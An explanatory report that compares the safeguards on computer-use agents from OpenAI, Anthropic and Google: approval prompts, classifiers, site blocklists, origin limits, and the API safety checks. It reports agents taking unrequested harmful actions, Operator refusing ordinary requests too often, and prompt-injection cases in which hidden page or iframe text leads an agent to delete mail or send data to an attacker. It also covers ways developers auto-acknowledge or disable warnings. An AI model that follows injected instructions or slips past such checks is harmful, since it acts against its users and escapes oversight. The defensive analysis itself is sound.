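If people stop reading prompts after seeing dozens of them, a product can ask less often. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes basing the decision to ask on the stakes of the action. For ordinary browsing, a log and a check afterwards may be enough, while a high-impact action generally needs a preview or approval. The agent should also prefer steps the user can undo, such as saving a draft or moving a file to the recycle bin.

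Operator wrote the whole email and asked for confirmation only before sending it. Asking late let one prompt cover many clicks and keystrokes, and let the user read the finished email before deciding.

A product can ask too late. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use ChatGPT agent and two other agents. Seven disliked checking the work only at the end, when an early mistake might have spoiled everything after it. ChatGPT agent let them take control at any time, but six said this left them unsure when to check.

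Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated when a check would save time. Each check takes a little of the user's time, but a longer gap between checks means more work to redo if something goes wrong. They tested the resulting schedule on 48 people, who also worked with agents that asked only at the end. With the schedule, tasks took 13.54% less time, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The method is better suited to catching mistakes than to stopping attacks, because it minimises the time a task takes and so might leave an irreversible payment unchecked between two prompts.

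Users can also settle some questions in advance. A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules before the assistant started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but this group had the worst protection of the three, with about 40% of the unrequested actions blocked. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Writing the rules also took time, so the group did not reliably save effort overall.

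### Approving a plan

People appear to take plans more seriously than individual steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans surely reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a safety concern, but a user who rejects a plan has probably read it.

In the classic side panel, Claude writes a plan from the user's request before it starts work, and it needs further approval to use a website that the plan does not list. The plan also limits attacks, because a page that later tricks Claude can direct it only to the listed sites unless the user approves another.

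*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level step. A plan to "email the invoice to the accountant" looks the same whether or not the agent later picks the wrong accountant from the address book. If the product shows every step instead, the user may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

Anthropic's newer side panel no longer asks the user to approve a plan. This is a little surprising, since Anthropic's own figures suggest that users review plans more carefully than anything else it asks them to approve. But the figures come from programmers, who may care more about the approach than someone booking a restaurant would.

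### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic relies mainly on automatic screening instead of asking the user. In a test with 1,053 people, its auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had allowed. Its performance did not decline over a long session.

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

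The case is weaker for the browser. Anthropic states that the data are specific to Claude Code. It commissioned a separate prompt injection test that included browser tasks, but the testers used their own browser connection, without the safeguards in Anthropic's Chrome extension. The extension's check is more difficult in some respects because it involves interpreting screenshots. Its mistakes could also be harder to reverse, since users can't recall an email once it reaches a stranger's inbox, whereas programmers often keep old versions of their files.

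The comparison also depends on how careful the user would otherwise have been. Anthropic concedes that someone who checks every action carefully may be worse off with the classifier. The classifier is an improvement for people who had stopped reading the prompts or turned them off.

People who approve actions automatically may still be supervising the agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching for signs of trouble instead of judging each step, which works better for problems they can see. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people often stepped in when an agent got stuck or clicked the wrong thing, but a successful prompt injection may produce no visible failure.

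Users could look for subtler signs in the reasoning that many agents display, but many users don't read it closely. In a survey of software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% said they sometimes skipped this reading or cut it short because they were tired, short of time or overloaded with information.

Anthropic still recommends that Claude in Chrome users stay close and review Claude's work, or consider switching back to Manual, when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. The Cowork panel defaults to Auto, so users there have to recognise such tasks and change the mode themselves.

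## Which websites and tasks do the products block?

A provider can keep an agent off a website by blocking it in the browser, and can also train the model to decline a task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, similarly distinguish between what an agent cannot do and what it will not do.

Suppose a planted comment misleads an agent into treating a bet as its user's request. A browser that checks every address against a blocklist containing the gambling site won't load it, regardless of the model's output. If training is the only safeguard, the model has to recognise the task as gambling, and the attacker can disguise it as something else, such as claiming a refund.

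A site block is also cruder than training a model to refuse certain tasks. Blocking a bank's website prevents the model from checking a balance as well as sending money, whereas a trained model can check the balance and still refuse to send money.

### OpenAI's blocked sites and refused tasks

OpenAI blocked Operator from websites that could enable harmful or illicit activities, but did not name them. According to Every's *We Tried OpenAI's New Agent*, it also blocked resource-intensive sites such as Figma, a design tool, and competitors' sites such as YouTube, for performance or legal reasons.

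OpenAI handled banking mainly by training Operator to decline transactions. It also trained Operator to decline high-stakes decisions, such as deciding on a job application. Operator refused 94% of these tasks in artificial test cases. OpenAI said it "fully" restricted Operator from buying or selling stocks, but it presumably enforced this through training too, in which case the restriction was incomplete.

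OpenAI kept refusals for the highest-risk tasks when it moved Operator to a newer model, o3, in 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists gambling, buying regulated goods and transferring money between accounts among the tasks that ChatGPT agent refused. The agent refused 97% of disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling, and 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers. The original Operator refused 92% of the high-stakes tasks, and the o3 version refused 98%. OpenAI does not explain the drop.

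ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in OpenAI's tests. However, a confirmation request does not block a transfer the user asked for, as a refusal would.

ChatGPT agent could still visit banking websites, under watch mode. OpenAI applied its blocklist to connectors as well as the browser. Connectors let the agent fetch data directly from services such as Google Drive, so it might otherwise have reached a blocked source through them.

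The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work leaves more of these decisions to the user. By default, it asks before opening any new website. Users can allow or block individual sites, and these choices override the general setting. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may restrict some actions, but it publishes no list of blocked categories or refused tasks for the cloud browser, so it is unclear whether the browser would still refuse a bank transfer.

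Like a site block, the default setting can stop a deceived model from opening a new site, because the user must approve it first. Users can weaken this safeguard by choosing "Auto approve". According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, ChatGPT then checks each site for relevance and risk and asks only about those that seem unsafe. A third setting, which OpenAI advises against, allows every website.

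### Anthropic's change on financial sites

Anthropic began with a stricter rule, blocking Claude from financial services, adult content and pirated content in the August 2025 pilot of its Chrome extension, according to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. It limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers.

Anthropic still blocks adult sites and known pirated content, but Claude can now open a financial site if the user gives permission. This seems to have changed after the start of 2026, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who ran their tests that January and February, describe the extension as blocking banking sites entirely.

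| Agent | Financial sites |
|---|---|
| Operator and ChatGPT agent | Open under watch mode, with trained refusals for some transactions |
| Cloud browser | Same permission setting as other sites |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Blocked |
| Claude in Chrome, late 2026 | Open with the user's permission |
| Gemini in Chrome | Confirmation before entering listed banking sites |

Anthropic gives no reason for the change. One plausible reason is that a full block also prevents harmless tasks, such as finding a payment on a statement. A user can approve access to a bank's site, but Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts and prohibits it from trading stocks or making other investment transactions.

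Anthropic thinks it unlikely that its block list covers every site in the categories it still blocks, and it asks users to report omissions.

### Chrome's limits for each task

In Chrome, Google limits the agent to the websites that a task needs. The limits apply to origins, the combinations of protocol, host and port that identify sites, such as `https://example.com`. Browsers already separate sites by origin under the same-origin policy, which stops a malicious page in one tab from reading a bank's page in another. An agent can undermine this separation by reading one site and typing what it learned into the next.

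Parker describes a design called Agent Origin Sets, which sorts the origins for each task into read-only origins, which the agent may read, and read-writable ones, where it may also click and type. For a user who wants the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable. Information from the recipe site could then go to the shop but not to an unrelated site.

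Before the main model can open a new origin, a variant of the User Alignment Critic checks whether that origin is relevant to the task. Chrome applies the same check when a page, rather than the model, starts the navigation.

Chrome can also hide parts of a page from the main model. Many pages contain iframes, which display content from another site, such as an advertisement. Under the full design, the main model never receives the contents of an iframe whose origin is outside the permitted set.

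Chrome also restricts the web addresses that the model writes to known, public ones, because an attacker could trick the agent into putting a private code into an address and opening it. That would send the code to the attacker's server.

The restriction on addresses is a fixed rule, but a model judges which sites are relevant. Chrome enforces the result outside the main model, so deceiving that model isn't enough to open an unrelated site, though the critic could still wrongly approve one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Google decides what is relevant, or how well the decision withstands malicious input.

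The first version tracked only the read-writable origins and left out the full design's read-only set, so it limited where the agent could act more than what it could read. This is consistent with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding that Chrome with Gemini read iframes from other origins when they asked it about a page. In August 2026, Berschadski wrote that Chrome limits an agent to origins strictly relevant to its task, but didn't mention whether Google had added the read-only set.

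### Lists set by administrators

Businesses can often restrict an agent more tightly than individual users do, because they know which sites their employees need for work. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends that they start with a restrictive allowlist (the only sites Claude may visit) and expand it over time. They can also add a blocklist of sites outside the categories Anthropic already blocks. Both lists apply to the Chrome extension and the browser built into Claude Cowork.

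These lists restrict Claude but not the employee. If someone types a blocked address into the Cowork browser, the page still loads with a warning banner, but Claude's tools do not work there. Anthropic applies stricter defaults to organisations that have enabled its settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The extension is off until an owner turns it on, and even then Claude can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes this default.

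With ChatGPT agent, businesses had to ask OpenAI to block a site. Administrators can now write the rules themselves for the desktop app's built-in browser and the Chrome extension, as OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains. They choose whether to allow or block sites by default, then add exceptions. They can also control uploads and downloads separately, so an agent could read a supplier's website without being able to send it files. If two site rules conflict, the blocking rule applies.

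However, the order of OpenAI's policies can lead an administrator to lift a block by mistake. If an administrator sets one team's policy to stop further processing, the system skips every policy below it, including the company-wide baseline. Blocks in that baseline then don't apply to the team unless the administrator repeats them.

OpenAI has separate rules for the desktop applications the agent may operate. The website rules cover only the built-in browser and Chrome through the extension, so an administrator who relies on a website blocklist should probably also use the application rules to keep the agent out of other browsers. OpenAI's guide does not extend the website rules to the cloud browser either.

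Google's controls for businesses focus more on data and access. Berschadski explains that Chrome Enterprise applies the same rules against leaking sensitive data to the agent as to the employee, and that the agent can't reach data the employee isn't authorised to see. He doesn't describe a separate list of sites for the agent. Access rules like these would not keep the agent out of a payroll system that the employee is allowed to use.

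### What a blocklist misses

A blocklist blocks only sites that someone has already identified, so an attacker can register a new domain and use it before anyone adds it to the list. An allowlist avoids this problem because it blocks every site that isn't on it, but it suits a company with a dozen approved tools better than someone comparing hotels across the web.

Neither list protects against an attack that arrives on a permitted site. In Anthropic's test, Claude deleted a user's mail after reading a malicious email, and the attack did not require it to leave the mailbox. Chrome's limits on origins would not prevent this if the user had asked for help with email, because the agent would need permission to act in the mailbox. Similar attacks can arrive in reviews on a shopping site or comments in a shared document.

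An attack can also come from content embedded in a permitted page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Atlas's agent mode on a page containing an iframe from another site. When they asked the agent for a summary, hidden instructions led it to copy the iframe's contents into a form that sent them to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with a malicious iframe stealing from the page around it. This second version is more worrying for ordinary browsing because the malicious iframe could be an advertisement.

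Claude's extension and Chrome with Gemini also read iframes from other sites, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not find a working prompt injection against either. They did not test whether a blocklist still applies when a blocked site is embedded in a permitted page. A blocklist applied only to the main page's address would miss the embedded site.

Stricter limits also block some legitimate tasks. OpenAI deliberately made Operator cautious at first. On a standard set of chat requests, Operator avoided unnecessary refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. These requests were not typical browser errands, so the result does not measure how often Operator refused ordinary tasks.

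Some tasks fail because the website blocks the agent. The publication Every found that Operator couldn't use Reddit because the site blocked AI agents. OpenAI now signs the cloud browser's requests so that websites can recognise them, and its guide, *ChatGPT Work's cloud browser allowlisting*, shows site owners how to let these requests through. Site owners still decide whether to allow them, and a user whose task is blocked has to try another site or open the page in an ordinary browser.

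## Which safeguards come with the API?

A developer who uses a computer-use API gets whatever caution the provider has trained into the model, and usually some screening on the provider's servers. OpenAI and Google send the screening results to the developer's application, and the developer chooses how it responds. Anthropic sends its warnings to Claude instead. None of the three APIs includes a takeover screen or a list of blocked websites, since both depend on the browser, which the developer runs.

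### OpenAI's safety checks

OpenAI introduced safety checks with computer-use-preview in March 2025. These are structured warnings that it attaches to a proposed action. Microsoft offered the same model on Azure to customers who registered and met its criteria. The example below is shortened from Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI*. In it, the model proposes a click, and screening has found suspicious text in the screenshot.

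```json
{
  "type": "computer_call",
  "action": {"type": "click", "x": 135, "y": 193},
  "pending_safety_checks": [
    {"id": "check_1", "code": "malicious_instructions", "message": "..."}
  ]
}
```

The `pending_safety_checks` list contains one warning. To continue, the application carries out the click, takes a new screenshot and sends it back with a copy of the warning in a second list, `acknowledged_safety_checks`. If the copy is missing, the API rejects the request and the task stops.

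The preview had three codes, and Microsoft told developers to involve the end user whenever one of them appeared.

| Code | What sets it off | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| `malicious_instructions` | The screenshot contains text that might change the model's behaviour | Review the action |
| `irrelevant_domain` | The current site seems unrelated to the conversation | Review the action |
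| `sensitive_domain` | The current site is a sensitive one | Watch the agent work |

The third code was the API's substitute for watch mode. Microsoft suggested measuring the user's activity on the page to check that someone was there.

Both domain checks ran only if the application reported the page's address in the `current_url` field. A screenshot could not replace it, because screenshots typically leave out the browser's address bar. Microsoft's full sample program sent the address, but a shorter example in the same guide did not. A developer who started from the shorter example got only the check for malicious instructions, and might never have noticed, because a skipped check looks the same as one that finds nothing.

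The domain checks also ran only after the browser had loaded a site, because the application sent OpenAI the address along with a screenshot of the page. If an attacker has tricked the model into opening an address that contains a private code, an `irrelevant_domain` warning can appear only after the code has reached the attacker's server. Chrome's origin check, by contrast, runs before the main model can open a new site.

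The acknowledgement also reaches the API after the action has happened. In Microsoft's sample program, the user types "y" to proceed, and the program clicks and then sends the acknowledgement. *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, which rents out browsers for agents, tells developers that a flagged action won't take effect until they acknowledge the warning. But Steel's own code sends the acknowledgement together with the screenshot that the action produced. OpenAI therefore can't prevent a flagged click, though it can refuse to continue the task afterwards.

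In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a developer describes running into this refusal unexpectedly. The developer's program controlled a Windows desktop and sometimes failed with an error, usually when the model had to click on an icon. The rejected request already contained a new screenshot, so the program had presumably carried out the flagged click. The developer asked how to stop the error or have the model ignore it. A later message shows a `malicious_instructions` warning, although the developer doesn't mention anything hostile on the screen. The warning may have been a false alarm, and a developer who sees several of those has a reason to acknowledge every warning automatically.

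### What remains in the present computer tool

OpenAI has retired the preview model but kept the safety checks. *Class ResponseComputerToolCall*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, lists pending safety checks next to the batches of actions that the newer tool returns. OpenAI's sample parcel program stops if it receives a safety check, and so does a second sample, which types a note on a Linux desktop. OpenAI advises developers to add a human approval step only when their application can handle one.

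It is less clear what OpenAI now checks for. Its current guides don't name the three codes, and their examples return a screenshot without the page's address. The check for malicious instructions could work as before, because it needs only the screenshot. The domain checks would need the address from somewhere else, so OpenAI may have dropped them. OpenAI's migration advice from June 2026 covers the new model, the tool's new name, the batches and a setting for shortening long conversations, but doesn't mention safety checks.

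A safety check has an identifier, a code and a message, but it doesn't specify which action it applies to. If the model proposes a click, some typing and a second click in one batch, and OpenAI attaches a safety check, the application can't tell which of the three is the problem, so the cautious response is to hold them all.

Developers who follow OpenAI's advice to have GPT-6 Astra write scripts may not get safety checks. The checks are part of the computer tool, but a script reaches the application as a function call, the general format for a model's requests to run something. OpenAI's sample loop for scripts doesn't look for safety checks, and OpenAI describes none for this method. OpenAI may screen the scripts in other ways, but the developer apparently loses the only structured warning that OpenAI provides.

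To compensate, the sample code prints each script and runs it only if someone types "yes". OpenAI calls this a conservative demonstration and warns that a developer who removes the confirmation prompt still needs rules for particular actions. The person answering the prompt also has to read code and work out what it would do to a web page.

A developer can also connect the model to browser controls on a remote server through MCP, a standard way of linking models to tools. In that case OpenAI's servers call the remote server, and they can send the application an approval request first. OpenAI can withhold the action until the application answers, which it can't do when the application carries out the actions itself.

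### When the model asks in plain text

Safety checks are separate from the confirmations that OpenAI trained its models to ask for. If the model itself asks the user to approve an order, the question arrives as ordinary text with no safety check attached. This confused at least one early developer, who explains in another forum thread, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, that the model asked to confirm an action but there was no safety check to acknowledge, and the documentation did not cover the case. Repeating the request made the model treat the task as complete.

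The application can presumably reply by sending "yes, go ahead" as the user's next message. OpenAI now advises developers to read the model's text once it stops proposing actions, because the text may be an answer or a request for help.

A model's question and its final report are both text without an action, so software can't easily tell them apart, and several sample programs have no check for the difference. Google's sample loop prints "Agent finished:" before any reply that contains no action, so a question about whether to place an order would appear as the result of a finished task. Anthropic's loop also ends when a reply contains no action. Microsoft's program handles this better, because it says that it is returning control to a human operator.

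When a program makes this mistake, it doesn't place the order, which is the safer outcome. But if tasks keep ending one step early, the developer has a reason to stop the model from requesting confirmation.

Developers can influence when the model stops to involve the user through the instructions they give it. OpenAI provides sample instructions they can adapt. Some make the model more cautious, for example by having it stop and alert the user when a page appears to contain a prompt injection. Others reduce interruptions by having it finish as much of the task as possible before asking and combine several clearly defined risky actions into one question. Google's guide includes a long system instruction that lists the actions that need approval and has the model do everything else without asking.

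A developer could remove confirmations the same way, by writing that the user has already approved all purchases. It is unclear how far each model would comply. In June 2026, OpenAI advised developers with their own tools to compare how well the model followed their confirmation policy, which suggests that its behaviour varies between setups. OpenAI also tells developers to enforce permissions in the application, because instructions to the model "complement these controls but do not replace them".

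Trained behaviour can also differ between the product and the API when they use different models. In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a model based on o3 but left the API on the one based on GPT-4o, so any change in how reliably the new model asked for confirmation or refused tasks affected Operator's users but not API developers. This difference has probably narrowed, since OpenAI now releases models such as GPT-6.1 Terra both to developers and in ChatGPT Work.

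### Google's safety decisions

Google screens each proposed action and can attach a `safety_decision` that classifies it as allowed, requiring confirmation, or blocked. If the action requires confirmation, the application should ask the end user. If the user agrees, the application carries out the action and sets `safety_acknowledgement` to true in the result it returns. Google leaves enforcing a block to the application, which should halt or handle the interruption some other way.

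Each decision comes with an explanation. In Google's example, the explanation for a click is "Must check check-box". A user who saw only those words couldn't tell whether checking the box would accept a contract or subscribe them to a newsletter. The application can also show the model's stated purpose for each action, which is more informative but may be wrong if the model has been deceived.

Google bases these decisions on seven policies:

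| Policy | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `FINANCIAL_TRANSACTIONS` | Payments, shop checkouts and regulated goods |
| `SENSITIVE_DATA_MODIFICATION` | Changes to health, financial or government records |
| `COMMUNICATION_TOOL` | Emails, chat messages and drafts |
| `ACCOUNT_CREATION` | New accounts on websites |
| `DATA_MODIFICATION` | Changes to files, data sharing and deletion |
| `USER_CONSENT_MANAGEMENT` | Cookie banners and privacy prompts |
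| `LEGAL_TERMS_AND_AGREEMENTS` | Terms of service and binding contracts |

Google's policies are closer to a product's confirmations than OpenAI's three codes were, because they describe what the agent is about to do. OpenAI's codes indicated whether the page contained hostile text or belonged to an unexpected or sensitive site. Mistakenly ordering the wrong size on a familiar shopping site would probably not have triggered an OpenAI safety check, so the user depended on the model to ask first. Under Google's financial policy, checkout should lead to a confirmation even if nothing looks wrong.

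None of the seven policies mentions logging in or solving a CAPTCHA, two of the steps at which Operator handed control to the user. A developer who wants the agent to stop at either step has to add a rule. Google's sample system instruction includes rules for both.

Google says the policy on cookie banners requires the user to take over, but the three possible decisions do not include a takeover, so the application has to provide one. Google shows how a developer can define a function called `yield_to_user`, which the model calls when a person has to step in, passing the reason.

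#### Switching policies off

A developer can turn off selected policies by naming them in the `disabled_safety_policies` setting. Google's example is an agent that archives old log files on a desktop, with `data_modification` disabled. Disabling it seems reasonable here, since confirming each file move would defeat the purpose of automating the task, but the policy also covers deleting and sharing data, so the developer loses that protection too.

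The application sends its settings with every request, so it can disable a policy for one task and keep it for the rest. For example, a company could disable the financial policy for an agent that tests its own checkout page with fake cards, but keep the policy for its shopping assistant.

Even with the policies in place, Google advised developers to avoid computer use for tasks involving critical decisions, sensitive data or actions where they could not correct a serious error. It gave this advice in May 2026, when the tool was still in preview.

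#### Prompt-injection detection

Google offers a separate scan for prompt injection, which is off by default. When a developer turns it on, Google checks each screenshot for hidden hostile instructions and blocks execution if it finds any. The scan works with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and later models. Developers can still use the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview for computer use, but apparently without the scan.

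Google's shortest example leaves the screenshot scan off, while most of its longer examples turn it on. The sample loop repeats the setting in every request. If a developer set it only in the first request, the API would presumably scan only the first screenshot, although hostile text is more likely to appear after the agent starts visiting pages.

Google doesn't explain why the scan is off by default. False alarms may be one reason, because a mistaken block can end a task, while an unnecessary confirmation request would only delay it. The developers who know least about prompt injection probably need the scan most and are the least likely to turn it on.

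### Anthropic's classifiers

According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, classifiers scan whatever the tool returns, including screenshots, by default and flag possible prompt injections. When they flag one, they steer Claude to check that the instruction came from the user before acting on it.

Anthropic's format has no equivalent of `pending_safety_checks` or `safety_decision`. For example, a user might ask Claude to compare two phone contracts, and one of the pages might contain an instruction to download a file. If the classifiers flag the page and Claude responds as intended, it will either ignore the instruction or ask the user about it. The application receives only the result, which is another proposed action or a question in plain text.

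The classifiers warn Claude rather than the application, so the application can't dismiss the warning, and Claude gets it even if the developer has written no safety code. But the application also can't record that the classifiers found something or alert the user. The defence also depends on Claude, the model the attacker is trying to fool. A warning should make Claude harder to fool, but if the attack still succeeds, the application receives a harmful action that looks like any other. OpenAI's method works even when the model is completely deceived, but it fails if the developer ignores the warning.

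In a 2025 version of the guide, Anthropic said that if a screenshot was flagged, the model would ask the user for confirmation before its next action. The current wording is less strict, since it allows Claude to settle the question without asking the user, perhaps by rereading the task. Anthropic may have changed Claude's behaviour or only the description.

Developers who don't want the classifiers have to contact Anthropic's support team, which takes more effort than changing a setting and lets Anthropic know which customers have opted out. As an example of when a developer might opt out, Anthropic gives uses without a human in the loop, where nobody would answer a question and the task would stall. Anthropic doesn't describe any conditions for granting an opt-out.

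Claude also has limits from its training that apply through the API. Anthropic says it limits Claude's ability to create accounts or to generate and share content on social media, but it doesn't specify how often Claude refuses.

Anthropic's API gives passwords much less protection than its browser extension, where a password manager can fill in a login without showing it to Claude. For API tasks that require logging in, Anthropic's guide suggests putting the username and password in the prompt, between labels that mark them as credentials. The password is then in Claude's context, and a successful prompt injection could make Claude type it into another site. Anthropic warns that logging in increases the risk from prompt injection. OpenAI tells API developers to keep credentials out of page text and screenshots, which is safer but means developers must find another way to sign in.

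### Removing actions from the model's choices

Google and Anthropic also let developers disable some of the model's actions, a safeguard that doesn't depend on detecting an attack. Google's API lets developers exclude actions such as clicking. Anthropic's tool has 17 actions, all on by default, and developers can disable each one separately.

An agent that only watches a dashboard for changes might need just screenshots, zooming and scrolling. Without clicking or typing, it can't send a message, whatever the dashboard displays. But most browser tasks need clicks, and a click can select a menu or place an order.

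This setting isn't quite a guarantee either. Anthropic tells developers to return an error if Claude calls an action they have withheld, so Claude may occasionally try one, and the application still has to reject the call.

### Acknowledging a warning without a person

OpenAI's API doesn't enforce human acknowledgment of its safety checks. *Input Items*, a page of OpenAI's API reference, describes them as checks that the developer has acknowledged, and lists the field for them as optional. Microsoft (2025) wrote in a blog post that the checks "require human acknowledgment before proceeding", but this describes how a developer should use them.

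One form of acknowledgement contains only the identifier, code and message that the application copies from the warning. Google's is the value "true". A developer's contract with the provider may require a person's approval, but the provider can't tell from either acknowledgement whether a person gave it or even saw the warning.

Steel's starter code for OpenAI's computer tool acknowledges every warning automatically. In the Python and TypeScript versions, this is a setting that is on by default. The Rust and Go versions still call the retired preview model. The Go version prints each warning before acknowledging it, so a person might see the warning but has no chance to object.

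Steel considers automatic acknowledgement suitable for a demonstration but tells developers to have a person approve each warning in production. Turning off automatic acknowledgement only makes the program raise an error when a warning arrives. The developer still has to write the approval screen, so leaving the setting on is the easiest way to keep the agent running. There is no good evidence on how many developers leave it on.

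Google's sample code has a similar weakness. Its function for getting the user's confirmation prints the explanation and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. A comment beside it gives "TERMINATE" as the alternative, so Google clearly meant it as a placeholder. If a developer copied it unchanged, the code would approve every action.

A developer could also miss the function, since Google presents it separately from the main example. The main loop doesn't check for a `safety_decision`, so it would treat an action that requires confirmation like any other and carry it out without printing the safety explanation.

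Microsoft's sample program prints the warning, asks whether to proceed, and ends the task unless the answer is "y". But the person answering may be a developer at a terminal rather than the customer who owns the account. To ask the customer, the developer has to add a prompt to the interface the customer sees.

Automatic approval can be careful when it follows a narrow rule. In one of OpenAI's samples, an agent fills in a visitor badge, and a coded approval rule allows it only to type the name "Mira" into one field and click one button. Such a rule is stricter than most people would be after dozens of prompts. Steel suggests that developers could automatically approve only specific codes. Steel's default and Google's placeholder are riskier because they approve everything, including the rare warning about a real attack.

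The table lists each signal with its default and the ways a developer can switch it off or get around it.

| Provider | Signal | Default | How a developer can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, retired preview | `malicious_instructions` | On | No setting, but the application could acknowledge it automatically |
| OpenAI, retired preview | `irrelevant_domain` and `sensitive_domain` | Active only if the application sent the page's address | Leave out the address |
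| OpenAI, present computer tool | `pending_safety_checks`, with no codes named in the current guides | On | No documented setting, but the application can acknowledge them automatically |
| OpenAI, scripts | No documented safety check | – | – |
| OpenAI, trained confirmations | A question in plain text | On | Instructions to the model can reduce them |
| Google | `safety_decision`, based on seven policies | On | Name a policy in `disabled_safety_policies`, or acknowledge automatically |
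| Google | Prompt-injection detection | Off | Leave it off |
| Anthropic | A warning that classifiers pass to Claude | On | Contact support |

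## What must a developer build to match a product?

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a 48-euro train ticket for Friday morning on a railway's website, which requires a login and a card payment. A finished product includes rules for when the agent should stop for the user and a screen where the user can take over. A developer who builds the same service on an API has to choose the rules, write the software that enforces them and limit what the browser can reach. The API providers publish advice and sample code, but they disagree on some points, and several samples lack checks that a purchase needs.

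### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI sorts risky actions by how closely the user has to be involved.

| Level | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Handover required | The user carries out the step | The final step of changing a password, getting past a warning about an insecure connection |
| Always confirm at the time of action | The agent asks immediately before the step | Paying, sending a message, deleting data, solving a CAPTCHA, installing software |
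| Prior approval may suffice | The agent goes ahead if the original request explicitly allows it | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit, uploading a file, passing an age check |

The user has to confirm the payment at checkout, even after asking the agent to buy the ticket. This makes sense because the user did not know the final price or the exact train when making the request.

OpenAI's guidance requires only prior approval for logging in, whereas Operator asked its user to take over at login forms. A developer can therefore let the agent log in to the railway's site if the user's request clearly allows it. "Buy me a ticket on the railway's site" probably isn't clear enough, because it doesn't mention an account, and OpenAI advises asking just before the action in unclear cases. "Log in to my railway account and buy a ticket" is clearer. The password needs approval too, since OpenAI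 counts it as sensitive data.

The guidance also lets an API agent solve a CAPTCHA after the user confirms, whereas Operator left CAPTCHAs to the user. OpenAI doesn't explain these differences. One possible reason is that many API agents work in accounts belonging to the developer's own company, where no customer's password is at risk.

Very few actions require the handover level. A handover has the advantage of showing the user the actual page. If the browser warns that it can't verify the railway's site, a user who takes over sees that warning, whereas a confirmation request may include only the model's description of it.

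Permission has to come from the user's own words. OpenAI treats what the user types as a valid instruction, but not text the user pastes from elsewhere. If the user pastes a colleague's email that gives the train time and adds "upgrade to first class", the agent can look up the train but still needs the user's permission to buy the upgrade.

### Typing counts as sending

OpenAI tells developers that typing sensitive data into a form counts as sending it, even if nobody submits the form. A web page can run code that reads each field as it changes, so a site can collect a card number from someone who never presses "Pay". Visiting a web address that contains sensitive data also counts as sending it, because the address goes to the site's server.

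Under this rule, the agent has to ask before typing the first digit of the card number, because the number is sensitive. Otherwise, it could follow OpenAI's general advice to ask as late as possible, filling in the whole checkout page and asking just before clicking "Pay". OpenAI also counts contact information as sensitive, so the agent needs approval to enter the passenger's email address too, either in the original request or at the form.

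The confirmation question should specify what data the agent will send, who will receive it and why. "Continue with payment?" leaves all of this out. A better question is "Send your card ending in 4417 to the railway and pay 48 euros for Friday's 9:12 train?" This can cover both typing the card number and paying.

Google's sample system instruction has the model ask later, after it has entered all the necessary information and before the final click. But the instruction also lists revealing a credit card number among the actions that need permission, so it is unclear whether the model should ask before typing the number or only before paying. This hardly matters on the real railway site, where the user is going to send the card number anyway, but if an attacker has led the agent to a copy of the site, the copy could record the number before the model asks the user.

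### Google's sample instruction and `yield_to_user`

Google's sample is stricter than OpenAI's guidance in other ways. It requires permission for every login, cookie banner, terms of service and file the agent saves. Buying the ticket could therefore produce five questions, about the cookie banner, the login, the railway's terms, the payment and the ticket download. Under OpenAI's guidance, a user who had approved the login and the use of personal details in advance might get only one. Five questions give the user more control in theory, but they also add to approval fatigue.

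The sample is less clear about what the model should do after the user answers. It tells the model never to solve a CAPTCHA, but also to ask the user to confirm "before performing these actions". A developer who wants the user to solve the CAPTCHA should say so explicitly.

The sample also varies by programming language. The Python and JavaScript versions include the full list of actions that need permission. The Java and Go versions omit the list but keep the sentence introducing it, followed by the rule to carry out everything else. A developer who copied the Java or Go version would tell the model to ask for permission without telling it which actions need it.

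Even with the full list, the model writes its question in plain text, which Google's sample loop wrongly treats as the end of the task. The `yield_to_user` function avoids this by making the request for the user to step in a function call, which software can recognise by name. In Google's example, a phone agent has to press a submit button and may need a second-factor code. Google withholds the normal click action, which gives the model a strong reason to turn to the user.

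The function is only a name and a description until the developer writes the code behind it. At the railway's login page, that code would have to pause the model, stop taking screenshots, show the user the live browser and let the user type in it. It would then take a new screenshot, because Google instructs the model to get one before continuing.

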